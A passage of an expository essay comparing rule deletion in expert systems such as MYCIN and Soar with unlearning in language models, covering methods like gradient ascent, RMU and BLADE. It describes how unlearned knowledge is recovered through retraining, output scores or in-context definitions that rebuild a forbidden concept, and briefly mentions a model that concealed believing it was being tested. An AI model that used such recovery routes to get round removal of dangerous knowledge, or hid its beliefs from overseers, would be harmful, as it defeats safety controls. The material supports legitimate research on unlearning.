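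One interpretation that fits MYCIN's formula uses the likelihood ratio λ, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When λ is at least 1, the certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ. M1's factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a λ of 2.5, and M2's factor of 0.5 to a λ of 2. If the two findings are independent in the required sense, their ratios multiply to 5, which gives a combined certainty factor of 0.8.

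Now suppose the findings overlap. Gram-positive staining has a λ of 4 by itself, or a factor of 0.75, but only doubles the ratio once the doctor knows about the clumps. An expert who set M2's number with M1 in mind would choose 0.5, and the two rules together would correctly give 0.8. If a supervisor deletes M1, MYCIN reports 0.5 when the correct factor for the remaining finding is 0.75. The deletion extends this error to every patient, when previously it affected only those whose bacteria nobody had checked for clumps.

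Deleting a rule can also correct an error. If every culture that grows in clumps is also gram-positive, M2 adds no new evidence once M1 has fired, so MYCIN counts the same evidence twice and reports 0.8. Without M2, it reports the correct 0.6.

The independence assumption fails even in simple cases. A year later, Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, imagined three jars of jelly beans. One holds a black bean and a white one, another two white beans, and the third two black ones. Someone picks a jar at random and draws beans from it, putting each one back. If the first bean is black, the chance that the jar is the mixed one stays at one in three, so the rule "black suggests the mixed jar" should have a factor of 0. If a white bean came first, a black one proves that the jar is the mixed one, so the factor should be 1. A rule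 can have only one factor, so the right number depends on whether the program also has rules about white beans.

The same problem arises whenever several pieces of evidence bear on three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, as often happens in diagnosis. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty* (2014) notes that MYCIN's creators assumed modularity without stating it. Heckerman and Horvitz report that the creators later acknowledged that many of MYCIN's rules were not modular.

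MYCIN's creators justified using certainty factors with evidence that the system performed as well as experts in its field. An imperfect set of these numbers can evidently work well as a whole. But the evidence is from the full rule set, so it does not show that MYCIN would do as well with one rule missing.

Deleting a rule about one hypothesis can also change what a rule about another should conclude. In a story Heckerman and Horvitz borrow, a neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes then hears a radio report of an earthquake, and an earthquake has set off the alarm before. In their rule-based version, the call supports burglary with a factor of 0.8 without the radio report but only 0.1 with it, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Someone could write a separate rule for each combination of clues, but each new clue could double the number of rules.

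They recommend a belief network instead. This is a diagram with arrows between related items, usually from causes to effects, and a table of probabilities for each item. When someone adds or deletes an item, an expert first reconsiders the arrows and then re-estimates the tables only for items whose incoming arrows have changed. If Holmes deleted "earthquake", he would have to re-estimate the tables for the alarm and the radio report, but he could keep the one for the phone call. The deletion still affects other knowledge, but the diagram shows him which tables to re-estimate.

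### Deletions that add behaviour

The robot's rules have no certainty factors, so they might seem safe to delete one at a time. But Heckerman and Horvitz's argument about certain rules also assumes that the rules are monotone, which means that adding a rule never takes a conclusion away:

```
if R is a subset of S, then C(R) is a subset of C(S)
```

A set of rules is monotone if adding a rule to any part of the set never removes a conclusion that part draws from a given situation. Deleting rules from a monotone set can therefore remove conclusions but never add one.

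B1, B2, B3, L1 and L2 form a monotone set. If a supervisor deletes any of them, the remaining rules will not favour any door that the full set did not. Adding L3 makes the set non-monotone, because L3 takes options away. If someone deletes L3 and the robot has a parcel for ward 6 at midnight, L1 still selects the unlocked ward door, and no remaining rule rejects it.

Besides rejections, non-monotone behaviour can come from rules that test that something is absent and rules that rank one option above another. The table gives an invented example of both kinds of rule.

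| Deleted rule | What it did | What the robot may now do |
|---|---|---|
| L3 | Rejected ward doors at night | Enter wards at night |
| A rule that marks wet floors as blocked, where B1 requires a door not to be blocked | Supplied the exception that B1 tests for | Drive across wet floors |
| A rule that prefers the goods lift to the visitors' lift | Put the goods lift first | Ride with visitors |

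Even in a monotone set, deleting a rule can lead to new behaviour if the system has to pick one option. Suppose two doors lead to the laundry and the robot always uses the east one. If a supervisor deletes the only rule that favours the east door, the robot may start using the west door. The rules had always allowed that, but people may never have seen the robot do it.

In Soar, deleting a preference can also lead to new rules. Without a reason to choose between two lifts, the robot may reach an impasse and work out an answer. If learning is on, it stores that answer as a chunk, a rule it would not otherwise have learned.

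A supervisor can use this distinction to decide where to test most carefully. Deleting a rule that only adds conclusions is unlikely to allow anything that was forbidden, as long as none of those conclusions is a rejection or a ranking and no other rule checks for their absence. A rule that rejects, ranks or supplies an exception needs closer testing, even if it looks minor.

### Correctness hidden in rules that order the options

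Soar's manual gives two examples of agents in which rules that only rank options affect whether the result of reasoning in a substate is correct. Such rules may look like the safest ones to delete because, in the traditional view the manual describes, they only make the search faster.

Deleting one rule can change other behaviour if the builder has put part of the test for a correct result into rules that prefer the operators leading to correct results. The manual warns: "The system will work correctly only when those productions are loaded." Suppose the delivery robot works out in a substate where to take a blood sample. One rule proposes every fridge in the building, another prefers the medical fridge, and a third, the final test, accepts any fridge. The robot always ends up at the medical fridge, so nobody notices that the final test is too loose. If a supervisor deletes the preference,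 the robot may leave the sample in the staff kitchen and record a successful delivery.

As in the stairs example, the robot's chunk leaves out the preference by default, so the robot could accept any fridge even while the preference is still in memory. Excising the chunk restores the right behaviour until the robot relearns the chunk, but only if nobody has deleted the preference. If Soar's *add-osk* setting was on, the chunk would include the condition that the fridge is medical. Someone could then delete the preference, replay a familiar delivery and see no change, because the chunk would still send the robot to the right place. The fault would appear only when the robot met a delivery that the chunk did not cover.

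In the manual's other example, the builder gives an operator a "worst" preference so that the agent tries it last. Suppose the robot reports a lift as broken only after pressing the button again and waiting. Its chunk may not record that these steps came first, and the robot will then report the next slow lift immediately.

Steier, Laird and colleagues (1987), in *Varieties of Learning in Soar*, describe a related source of overgeneral chunks, in which an agent draws a conclusion because it has nothing left to do. Their example is finding the highest number in a set by comparing its members one at a time. The agent knows it has finished when there are no more numbers to compare, but the chunk leaves that condition out. After the agent finds that 8 is the highest of 3, 8 and 5, such a chunk could give the same answer for a set that also contains 9. Steier and colleagues say that including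 such conditions may be logically possible but would take too much computation.

Soar has a similar difficulty with exceptions. If a rule tests that something is absent from the substate, chunking ignores the test, because it has no clear way to describe when that item would be absent. A user can make Soar reject chunks based on such reasoning, but in some agents this prevents all learning.

Systems other than Soar also have this weakness. Explanation-based learning looks for the weakest conditions under which a proof succeeds. If the proof depended on a control rule that the explanation leaves out, the learned rule can be too general. PRODIGY's explanations include the rules that select and reject options but omit those that only prefer one option to another. Including all the control knowledge removes this source of error, but it can make the learned rules narrower, so the system may have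 to learn more of them.

A supervisor cannot reliably tell how important a rule is from its form. The preference for the medical fridge looks just like the preference for the goods lift, and a supervisor would need to know how the rest of the program tests its results to tell which one keeps blood samples out of the kitchen.

### How much testing would it take?

A supervisor could test a deletion directly by running the system with and without the rule. If there are n rules, there are n ways to delete one of them, n(n − 1)/2 ways to delete two, and 2ⁿ possible subsets to keep. For 1,000 rules, at one minute a test, the figures are:

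| Tests | Formula | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule deleted alone | n | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Each pair deleted | n(n − 1)/2 | 499,500 | 347 days |
| Every subset | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰¹ | far longer than the age of the universe |

For the system that had learned 113,938 rules, testing every pair would take about 12,000 years at one minute per test. One minute is optimistic, because each test has to cover many situations, and just twenty yes-or-no facts about the hospital can combine in more than a million ways.

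These totals overstate the work for a supervisor who wants to delete only L1, which takes one comparison between the current rules and the same rules without L1. But the result applies only to that set of rules, just as a rule's utility in PRODIGY depends on the others in memory. Once the robot has learned fifty more chunks or the supervisor has deleted another rule, the comparison is out of date.

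Testing single deletions also misses rules that back each other up, like two that each keep the robot out of an isolation ward. A supervisor can look for such cases by testing only pairs of rules that reject options. If 20 of the 1,000 rules do this, they form 190 pairs, which would take just over three hours to test.

Dependency analysis can narrow the search further. One rule affects another directly only if it changes something that the other tests, or if both influence the same decision. L3 rejects doors, so it has no direct effect on a rule about when to recharge the battery. If each of the 1,000 rules is connected to ten others in this way, testing the 5,000 connected pairs would take three and a half days instead of 347. Soar already does this kind of analysis when it traces a result back through the rules that produced it.

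However, that analysis can miss connections. When several rules create the same type of preference for an option, Soar's trace of the relevant preferences includes only the first one it encounters. The rules that created the others may be back-ups that a supervisor needs to know about.

Rules can also affect each other through the outside world. Without L3, the robot may spend part of the night on a ward, where its battery runs low and it unplugs a piece of equipment to recharge. The recharging rule does not test anything L3 produces, so a diagram of the rules would show no link between them. The connection exists only because L3 affects where the robot goes. Finding this connection requires a realistic simulation or a trial in the building.

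Such a trial is less risky if the supervisor disables the rule before deleting it, because they can restore it at the first sign of trouble. A month of ordinary work with the rule disabled also covers far more situations than twenty replayed deliveries. This kind of trial is reasonable for a shortcut like L1, where the worst likely result is a delay. For a rule that may keep the robot out of an isolation ward, the supervisor should use a simulator first, because restoring the rule afterwards won't undo the harm.

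Restoring a rule also does not undo what the robot learned without it. If the robot stored a chunk that sends samples to the kitchen fridge, that chunk may keep firing after the preference for the medical fridge is restored. The supervisor should turn learning off during the trial or afterwards excise the chunks the robot learned during it.

### Maintaining large expert systems

Companies' experience of changing rules in working systems offers some practical evidence about premise 3. The best-known case is XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computer systems. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON performed satisfactorily but became increasingly difficult to change. DEC developed a new rule language,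 RIME, to make XCON's successor easier to maintain.

XCON's rules were as separate on the page as the robot's are, yet DEC found them hard enough to maintain to justify a new language. This counts against the idea that separate rules are enough to make a large system easy to change. But maintainers changed half of the 6,200 rules each year, or about 12 every working day, and the program went on working well. Skilled maintainers can evidently keep such a system in order with considerable effort.

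The evidence is indirect because these figures combine different kinds of change. They do not measure how often deleting one rule broke something else, and some of the difficulty must have come from keeping up with DEC's products. An overseer would want a log of which deletions caused faults elsewhere and how long each fault took to find.

Many production systems use a built-in strategy to choose among matching rules, for instance by favouring the one with the most specific conditions. If someone deletes a specific rule, a more general one may fire in its place. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* describes a system designed to make such interactions easier to predict. It replaces the implicit strategy with explicit control, in which each rule calls a function and the system runs the most specific version that applies. Deleting a specific version could still bring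 a general one into use, but a maintainer could see in advance which one.

Legal expert systems face the problem of deletion more directly, because legislatures repeal laws as well as pass them. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, say that such changes come at irregular, unpredictable intervals, and that the difficulty of adapting to them has limited the practical use of these systems. Suppose a program has a rule that excludes students from housing benefit, and parliament repeals the exclusion. Deleting the rule makes students eligible, as it should. But if a programmer had also relied on that rule to keep students out of a separate heating scheme, deleting it would let them into that scheme too, although parliament had not changed the law on heating.

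## How is knowledge removed from a neural network?

A neural network has nothing like Soar's *excise* command, because each of its weights serves many purposes. Weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs at each step, and a large language model, a network that learns to predict text, has billions of them. Each batch of training text slightly changes many weights, and the next batch changes the same ones again. Anyone with the model's file can set a weight to zero, but no single weight corresponds to a fact or habit that a supervisor might want to remove.

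Suppose the hospital replaces the delivery robot's rules with a network and trains it on recordings of 100,000 deliveries, 200 of which went through the pharmacy door. The supervisor can erase those 200 recordings, but the robot will still use the pharmacy door because erasing them doesn't change the network's weights. To change the behaviour, someone has to train the network again, either from scratch or from its current state.

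### Retraining without the data

Let D be the training data and F, the "forget set", the part to remove. Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights, so an unlearning method is exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training on D without F would. Approximate methods adjust the trained model and aim to come close to this. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the same goal in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, and consider full retraining infeasible for large language models.

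Even retraining a network without the unwanted data may not remove the knowledge. If another 30 recordings show the pharmacy door but are mislabeled, the supervisor will miss them, and the new network can learn the route from them. A language model may also deduce a missing fact from others.

The nearest thing to a removable part comes from dividing the data before training. Bourtoule and colleagues published a scheme for this in 2021, called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. For the robot, it would work like this:

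1. The developer divides the 100,000 recordings at random into 20 shards of 5,000.
2. The developer trains a separate network on each shard.
3. Within a shard, the developer adds the recordings in slices of 1,000 and saves a copy of the network before each addition.
4. When the robot reaches a junction, the 20 networks vote on which door to take.

To remove one recording, the developer goes back to the copy of the network saved before the recording's slice was added and repeats the training from there without the recording. The other 19 networks were not trained on it, so they need no change. The removal is exact and takes at most about a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining.

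SISA saves much less retraining when there are more recordings to remove. Random division would put about ten of the 200 pharmacy recordings in each shard, so the developer would have to retrain all 20 networks. The developer could avoid this by putting them all in one shard, but only by guessing before training what someone would later want to remove. Each network also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which tends to make it less accurate. And SISA removes the influence of chosen recordings, whereas a supervisor excises L1 because of what it makes the robot do.

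### Training against a forget set

Hu and colleagues sort approximate methods for language models by what they change. Some change the prompt, and others change how the program picks words from the network's scores. Both leave the network itself unchanged, so they override the knowledge without removing it. A third group changes the weights through further training, called fine-tuning.

Gradient ascent is the simplest of these. Ordinary training lowers the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the training text, and gradient ascent raises it on the forget set. Developers usually add a retain set, a sample of material that the model should still handle well. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the combined loss, which training then minimises, as

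```
loss = −(loss on forget set) + α × (loss on retain set)
```

where α sets how much the retained material counts.

The first term has no lower bound, because the model can always make a passage less probable. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability and damages other abilities. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) measured this damage in *BLADE*, using a benchmark of 200 invented authors and a model with about a billion weights. When they used gradient ascent alone to unlearn a tenth of the authors, the model's score on material it should have kept fell to zero. With a retain term the score was 0.435, and a model retrained without those authors scored 0.591.

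Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, pushes less hard as it succeeds. Let r be the probability that the current model gives a forget-set passage, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The NPO loss in Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, simplifies to

```
loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β)
```

Each training step then pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods are identical. As r approaches 0, so does the multiplier. With β at 0.1, the value Toufikuzzaman and colleagues used on the invented authors, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once a passage is ten billion times less probable than before. For a passage of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), this requires the probability of each token to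 fall by only 37%.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the network's internal state. At each layer, the network represents a token as a list of numbers, called its activations. RMU picks a random direction u and trains the model so that, on forget-set text, the activations h(t) at a chosen layer move towards a fixed multiple of u:

```
forget loss = average over texts of  Σ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²
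```

The sum runs over the tokens t in a text, and c sets how far along u the target lies. A second term keeps the activations on other text close to their original values. Later layers then receive little information they can use to answer questions about the unlearned material.

All three losses measure how the model responds to forget-set text. A model can satisfy them through removal, where its weights no longer contain the knowledge, or through suppression, where the weights still contain it but the model no longer produces it.

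### Switching off a located component

Unlearning would be more like cutting out a rule if researchers could find the part of a network that holds a piece of knowledge and switch it off. They often try this in experiments called ablations, setting a component's output to zero or to its average to see what changes. The component may be a single neuron or an attention head, which moves information from one position in a text to another.

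But other components can compensate for an ablated one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they ablated those heads, other heads that had previously done little of the copying took over. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a larger model, a later layer partly compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. In both cases the compensation appeared immediately, without further training.

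Rules can also back each other up, but a supervisor can search them for every rule that rejects a door. In a network, a back-up component may show little sign of its role until the main one is removed. As with a disabled rule, if a behaviour survives an ablation, the ablated component may still have produced it beforehand. Even if the behaviour stops on the tested sentences, the network may still be able to use the knowledge when the wording changes.

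Researchers disagree about how far they can locate knowledge. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. A complete account has proved difficult, and over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

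Methods for reading a network's internal state are advancing without this breakdown into parts. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one model to describe another's activations in words, and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Such a description may help an overseer see what to worry about, but it doesn't identify a part to delete.

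In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata is much more optimistic about finding meaningful parts. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each side is a "pole". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

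If the new estimate is right, single neurons are better candidates for removal than many researchers had thought. But the estimate concerns what neurons respond to, not the effects of removing them. Cammarata's examples include a neuron for the *Titanic* that also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Removing it might also affect how the network handles those subjects, and some facts about the *Titanic* could survive elsewhere in the network.

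### Testing for hidden knowledge

Deeb and Roger define removal with a question whose answer nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete if the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different had the answer been the other year. In symbols,

```
I(U(θ); Y) = 0
```

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights and U(θ) is the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so researchers need a test that estimates it.

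Questioning the model can show that knowledge remains, but a wrong answer could mean that the knowledge was either removed or suppressed. Some researchers have instead retrained models on the unlearned facts and measured how quickly they relearn them. The results are hard to interpret because the retraining supplies the facts, so a network that relearns a fact from a textbook may have learned it from the textbook alone. By contrast, a Soar agent that relearns a deleted chunk from its base rules must still have had the knowledge needed to derive it.

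Deeb and Roger's test avoids this difficulty. They chose facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since learning the first group could not help the model guess the rest, a large improvement on the remaining fifth had to come from information still in the weights.

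After this retraining, the unlearned model's accuracy on facts learned in its original training was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This held for gradient ascent with a retain term, for RMU and for training on wrong answers, as long as the unlearning had reduced accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Stronger unlearning did not prevent the recovery. In one test on dates, retraining brought back much of the unlearned material even though RMU had cut accuracy on other material to 25%.

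Guessing gives 25% on questions with four choices, so if the original model scored 68%, a model with no knowledge of the facts would still appear to recover 37% of the original accuracy. The 88% result is far above that, so most of the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed.

Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented birthdays that they had added to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high after RMU but below 35% after the other two methods, perhaps because fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to undo. They used only one such set of facts, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then test whether it can unlearn them.

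The test is better at exposing hidden knowledge than at proving that knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger expect that it could fail if a model hid each fact in a separate place, because recovering some facts might not recover the rest. To check this, they trained a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and the test raised it back to 83%. They say it is unclear whether hiding that arises naturally would be as easy to expose.

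Hu and colleagues found hidden knowledge without retraining. They taught a model private details of 400 invented people, then used several methods to make it unlearn some of those details. After one version of gradient ascent, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense that contained no postcode, but they could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes from the scores it gave to possible letters and digits. Storing the weights less precisely had brought back unlearned facts in earlier research but recovered little here, so a model can pass one test for hidden knowledge and fail another.

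### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for these recoveries. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and looked for the directions in which they varied most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest. Unlearning mainly changed the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in the dominant directions, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

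Their simplified mathematical analysis predicts how much of the change retraining will reverse in a given direction:

```
share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance × training steps)
```

Here c is a constant and the variance is the variance of the activations in the chosen direction. If retraining reverses 95% of the change in one direction, it should reverse only 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The formula treats training as approximately linear, so it helps explain the pattern but does not give exact forecasts.

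Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. This steers the changes towards the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains some layers to produce outputs unlike their original ones. They also combined MCU with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The table gives percentage accuracy on Deeb and Roger's type of test, first after unlearning and then after retraining on the other facts.

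| | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With all three techniques together, accuracy after retraining stays within seven points of guessing. The model's score on a test of general knowledge, originally 65.1, falls by at most 1.3 points, whereas RMU alone lowers it by 8 to 20 points. This is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, and most of it comes from CIR. On the cybersecurity questions, CIR lowers the score after retraining by 18.6 points and MCU lowers it by a further 5.6.

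The choice of directions seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues subtracted random directions instead of the dominant ones, the cybersecurity score after retraining was 37.6, about the same as without MCU. On the biology questions, however, subtracting only two directions gave a score of 36.7, which was worse than leaving MCU out.

It is less clear whether the combined method removes the knowledge. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as storing information specific to individual samples. If so, MCU may be hiding facts one at a time, which is the case where Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail. The low scores could mean that the facts are gone, or that they remain but relearning some no longer exposes the others. An audit of the model's internal scores, like Hu and colleagues', might help show which is true.

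### BLADE before and after relearning

BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues developed, trains the model to be uncertain about the forget set. Its loss for each token is

```
forget loss = max(0, τ × log V − H)
```

where H is the entropy (the uncertainty) of the model's prediction and V is the number of tokens it can choose from. The greatest possible entropy is log V. With τ at 0.7, the loss reaches zero once the prediction is 70% as uncertain as it could be, and training then stops pushing on that token. Before each unlearning step, BLADE also takes a few training steps on the retain set to repair any damage.

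BLADE changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the frozen original model. Switching the adapter off restores the original model, which is useful if the unlearning goes wrong. This resembles disabling a rule, except that the detachable part holds the unlearning, while the knowledge stays in the frozen weights. Anyone who can detach the adapter can therefore recover the knowledge. A developer can prevent this by merging the adapter into the weights before passing the model on.

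The next table compares BLADE with exact retraining after the removal of a tenth of the invented authors.

| | Retrained model | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| Score on retained material | 0.591 | 0.593 |
| Average probability of the unlearned answers | 0.116 | 0.009 |
| Overlap between its answers and the unlearned ones | 0.379 | 0.039 |
| Composite score | 0.677 | 0.803 |

BLADE gets a better composite score than a model that never saw the data. A model that knows nothing about an author can still guess part of an answer, perhaps from the wording of the question, but BLADE pushes the right answers well below the level of such guesses. Doing so improves the composite score, which therefore measures how thoroughly a model avoids the answers rather than how closely it matches exact unlearning. BLADE also sometimes responds to questions about the unlearned authors with strings that aren't language,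 which could reveal the removal.

After BLADE, a model holds up well against people who can only prompt it. Two prompts designed to extract the answers succeeded about 2.5% of the time, compared with 26% for gradient ascent on the smallest forget set. BLADE also tolerates repeated use. In a test on news articles, its composite score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 through four successive removals, while the strongest competing method fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two. An overseer who expects to remove knowledge regularly would need this stability.

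BLADE does much worse against someone who can retrain the model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained the unlearned models on the forget set once and measured the composite score again. The score fell by an average of 69% across two model sizes and three forget set sizes, from about 0.82 to 0.25. The competing method's score fell by 61%. These figures come from a single run of each experiment.

These results are not comparable with Xiao and colleagues' results, because this additional training included the answers used in the test. Some of the fall in BLADE's score may reflect new learning rather than the return of hidden knowledge. Giving the same training to the retrained model, which never saw those authors, would help separate the two. If that model learned the answers just as quickly, the fall in BLADE's score would not be evidence that BLADE had left them in the weights.

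## How do the two compare when pieces of knowledge imply one another?

When the supervisor deleted L1, the robot still went through the same door, because B1 and B2 implied the same choice. Similarly, even if unlearning removes every trace of a fact from a language model's weights, the model may still hold other facts that imply it. In 2024 Wu and colleagues set a stricter goal, deep unlearning, which is to remove a fact so that it also can't be deduced from the facts that remain.

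### A fact and the facts behind it

The definition starts with a knowledge base K (the facts the model knows), a set R of deduction rules, and a target fact k. If U is the set of facts the model loses, the unlearning is deep when

```
k is not in closure(K − U, R)
```

The closure is everything that follows from the remaining facts after applying the rules any number of times. A model that had forgotten everything would pass this test, so a second definition limits how much is forgotten. U is a minimal deep unlearning set if it passes the test and no smaller subset of it does.

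An invented family shows how this works:

```
F1  Leo is Carla's child   (the target)
F2  Carla is Leo's mother
F3  Hugo is Carla's husband
F4  Hugo is Leo's father
F5  Carla is Hugo's wife

R1  x is z's mother → z is x's child
R2  y is x's husband and y is z's father → z is x's child
R3  x is y's wife → y is x's husband
```

If the model forgets only F1, R1 restores it from F2. If the model forgets F2 as well, R2 restores F1 from F3 and F4. Forgetting F3 too would not help, because R3 restores F3 from F5. To keep F1 from being restored, the model must forget one of two minimal sets, {F1, F2, F4} or {F1, F2, F3, F5}. With the first, it forgets who Leo's father is, and with the second, it forgets that Carla and Hugo are married. The supervisor faced the same kind of choice between minimal sets of the robot's rules to remove.

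Wu and colleagues tested this on Eval-DU, a benchmark that *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as 700 facts about 100 invented people, with 48 logical rules. The facts cover family relationships, birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Wu and colleagues taught them to four models with between 1.3 and 8 billion weights, then made each model unlearn 55 family facts, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, the task vector method and "Who's Harry Potter". The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target fact, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model's weights. "Who's Harry Potter" also trains such a copy, but uses it to lower the probability of the words the copy favours.

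Recall is the share of a minimal set that the model has forgotten, measured on whichever set it has come closest to forgetting completely. If a model forgot F1 and F2, its recall would be two thirds. Accuracy is the share of the other facts that the model still gets right. The table shows average accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| | GPT2-XL | Phi-1.5 | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
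| Gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Task vector | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

No method reached 0.8 on both measures, even though each run had only one fact to remove. The recall threshold is also lenient. Removing a minimal set blocks deduction of the target only if every fact in the set is removed, so a model that has lost 80% of one and nothing else can still deduce the target.

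Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little loss of accuracy, so most of the difficulty came from also removing the supporting facts, which could number more than ten. The damage was mainly to related knowledge. On the two Llama models, accuracy after gradient ascent stayed above 0.8 on biographical facts but was only about 0.6 on family facts. Results could be worse for knowledge from a model's original training, since Deeb and Roger found that some methods remove recently taught facts more thoroughly.

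### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from using a forbidden concept. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which the model can build from them. Their example has six axioms (ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops) and three theorems:

```
Cat    = ear, eye and tail
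Tiger  = Cat, big and striped
Zebra  = big, striped and gallops
```

Suppose a developer forbids all discussion of tigers and removes the concept completely from a model. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and the developer can't remove "big" and "striped" without damaging "zebra". A user can then write in the prompt that a "grolf" is a big striped cat and ask about grolfs. Language models can use definitions given in a prompt, an ability known as in-context learning, so the model can reason about grolfs as it once did about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning.

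Better unlearning methods would not help, because the best possible result is a model that never saw the concept, and a user can still define the concept for it. Their more serious example is a model that has never seen the word "bomb" but knows enough chemistry to work out a recipe when a user describes a substance with the right properties. They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, but expect filters to have limits too.

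The argument has four premises:

1. The model retains the parts from which someone could rebuild the concept.
2. Removing those parts would do too much harm to permitted uses.
3. Someone can describe the concept to the model.
4. The model can reason from the description to the forbidden result.

Premise 1 does not hold for arbitrary facts. Nothing else a model has learned implies a private person's postcode, for example, and a user who types the postcode into a prompt learns nothing from the model. For this reason, Shumailov and colleagues limit their argument to regulating content and exclude privacy.

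Premise 3 matters most when a short description lets a user get much more knowledge from the model than the description contains. If the user has to supply the whole recipe, the model adds little. In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues show that some tests of unlearning also supply the model with substantial new information. Deeb and Roger designed their test to avoid this problem.

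Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiment on premise 4, but *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) offers some evidence. The paper tested whether three models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, could reinvent 20 well-known algorithms after unlearning them. After unlearning, between 90% and 96% of the models' answers to test questions revealed no knowledge of the algorithm. Without hints, at least one model recovered each of 11 algorithms, but none recovered the other 9. The models may have partly remembered some of the 11, since the unlearning was not guaranteed to be complete.

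A system can therefore hold all the parts of an idea and still fail to put them together. Hints helped a lot, though. With more explicit guidance, one unlearned model succeeded more often on average than the original model had. This fits the argument of *UnUnlearning*, in which the user supplies the missing idea. Larger models reason much better than these three, so the nine failures are weak evidence of what the strongest models could reinvent.

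Someone could restore a deleted rule in a similar way, by loading it again or by giving the robot an instruction that has the same effect. A supervisor can prevent this by restricting who may load rules and give instructions. This is much harder to prevent in a language model, because users need to write prompts for ordinary work.

### Inference after unlearning

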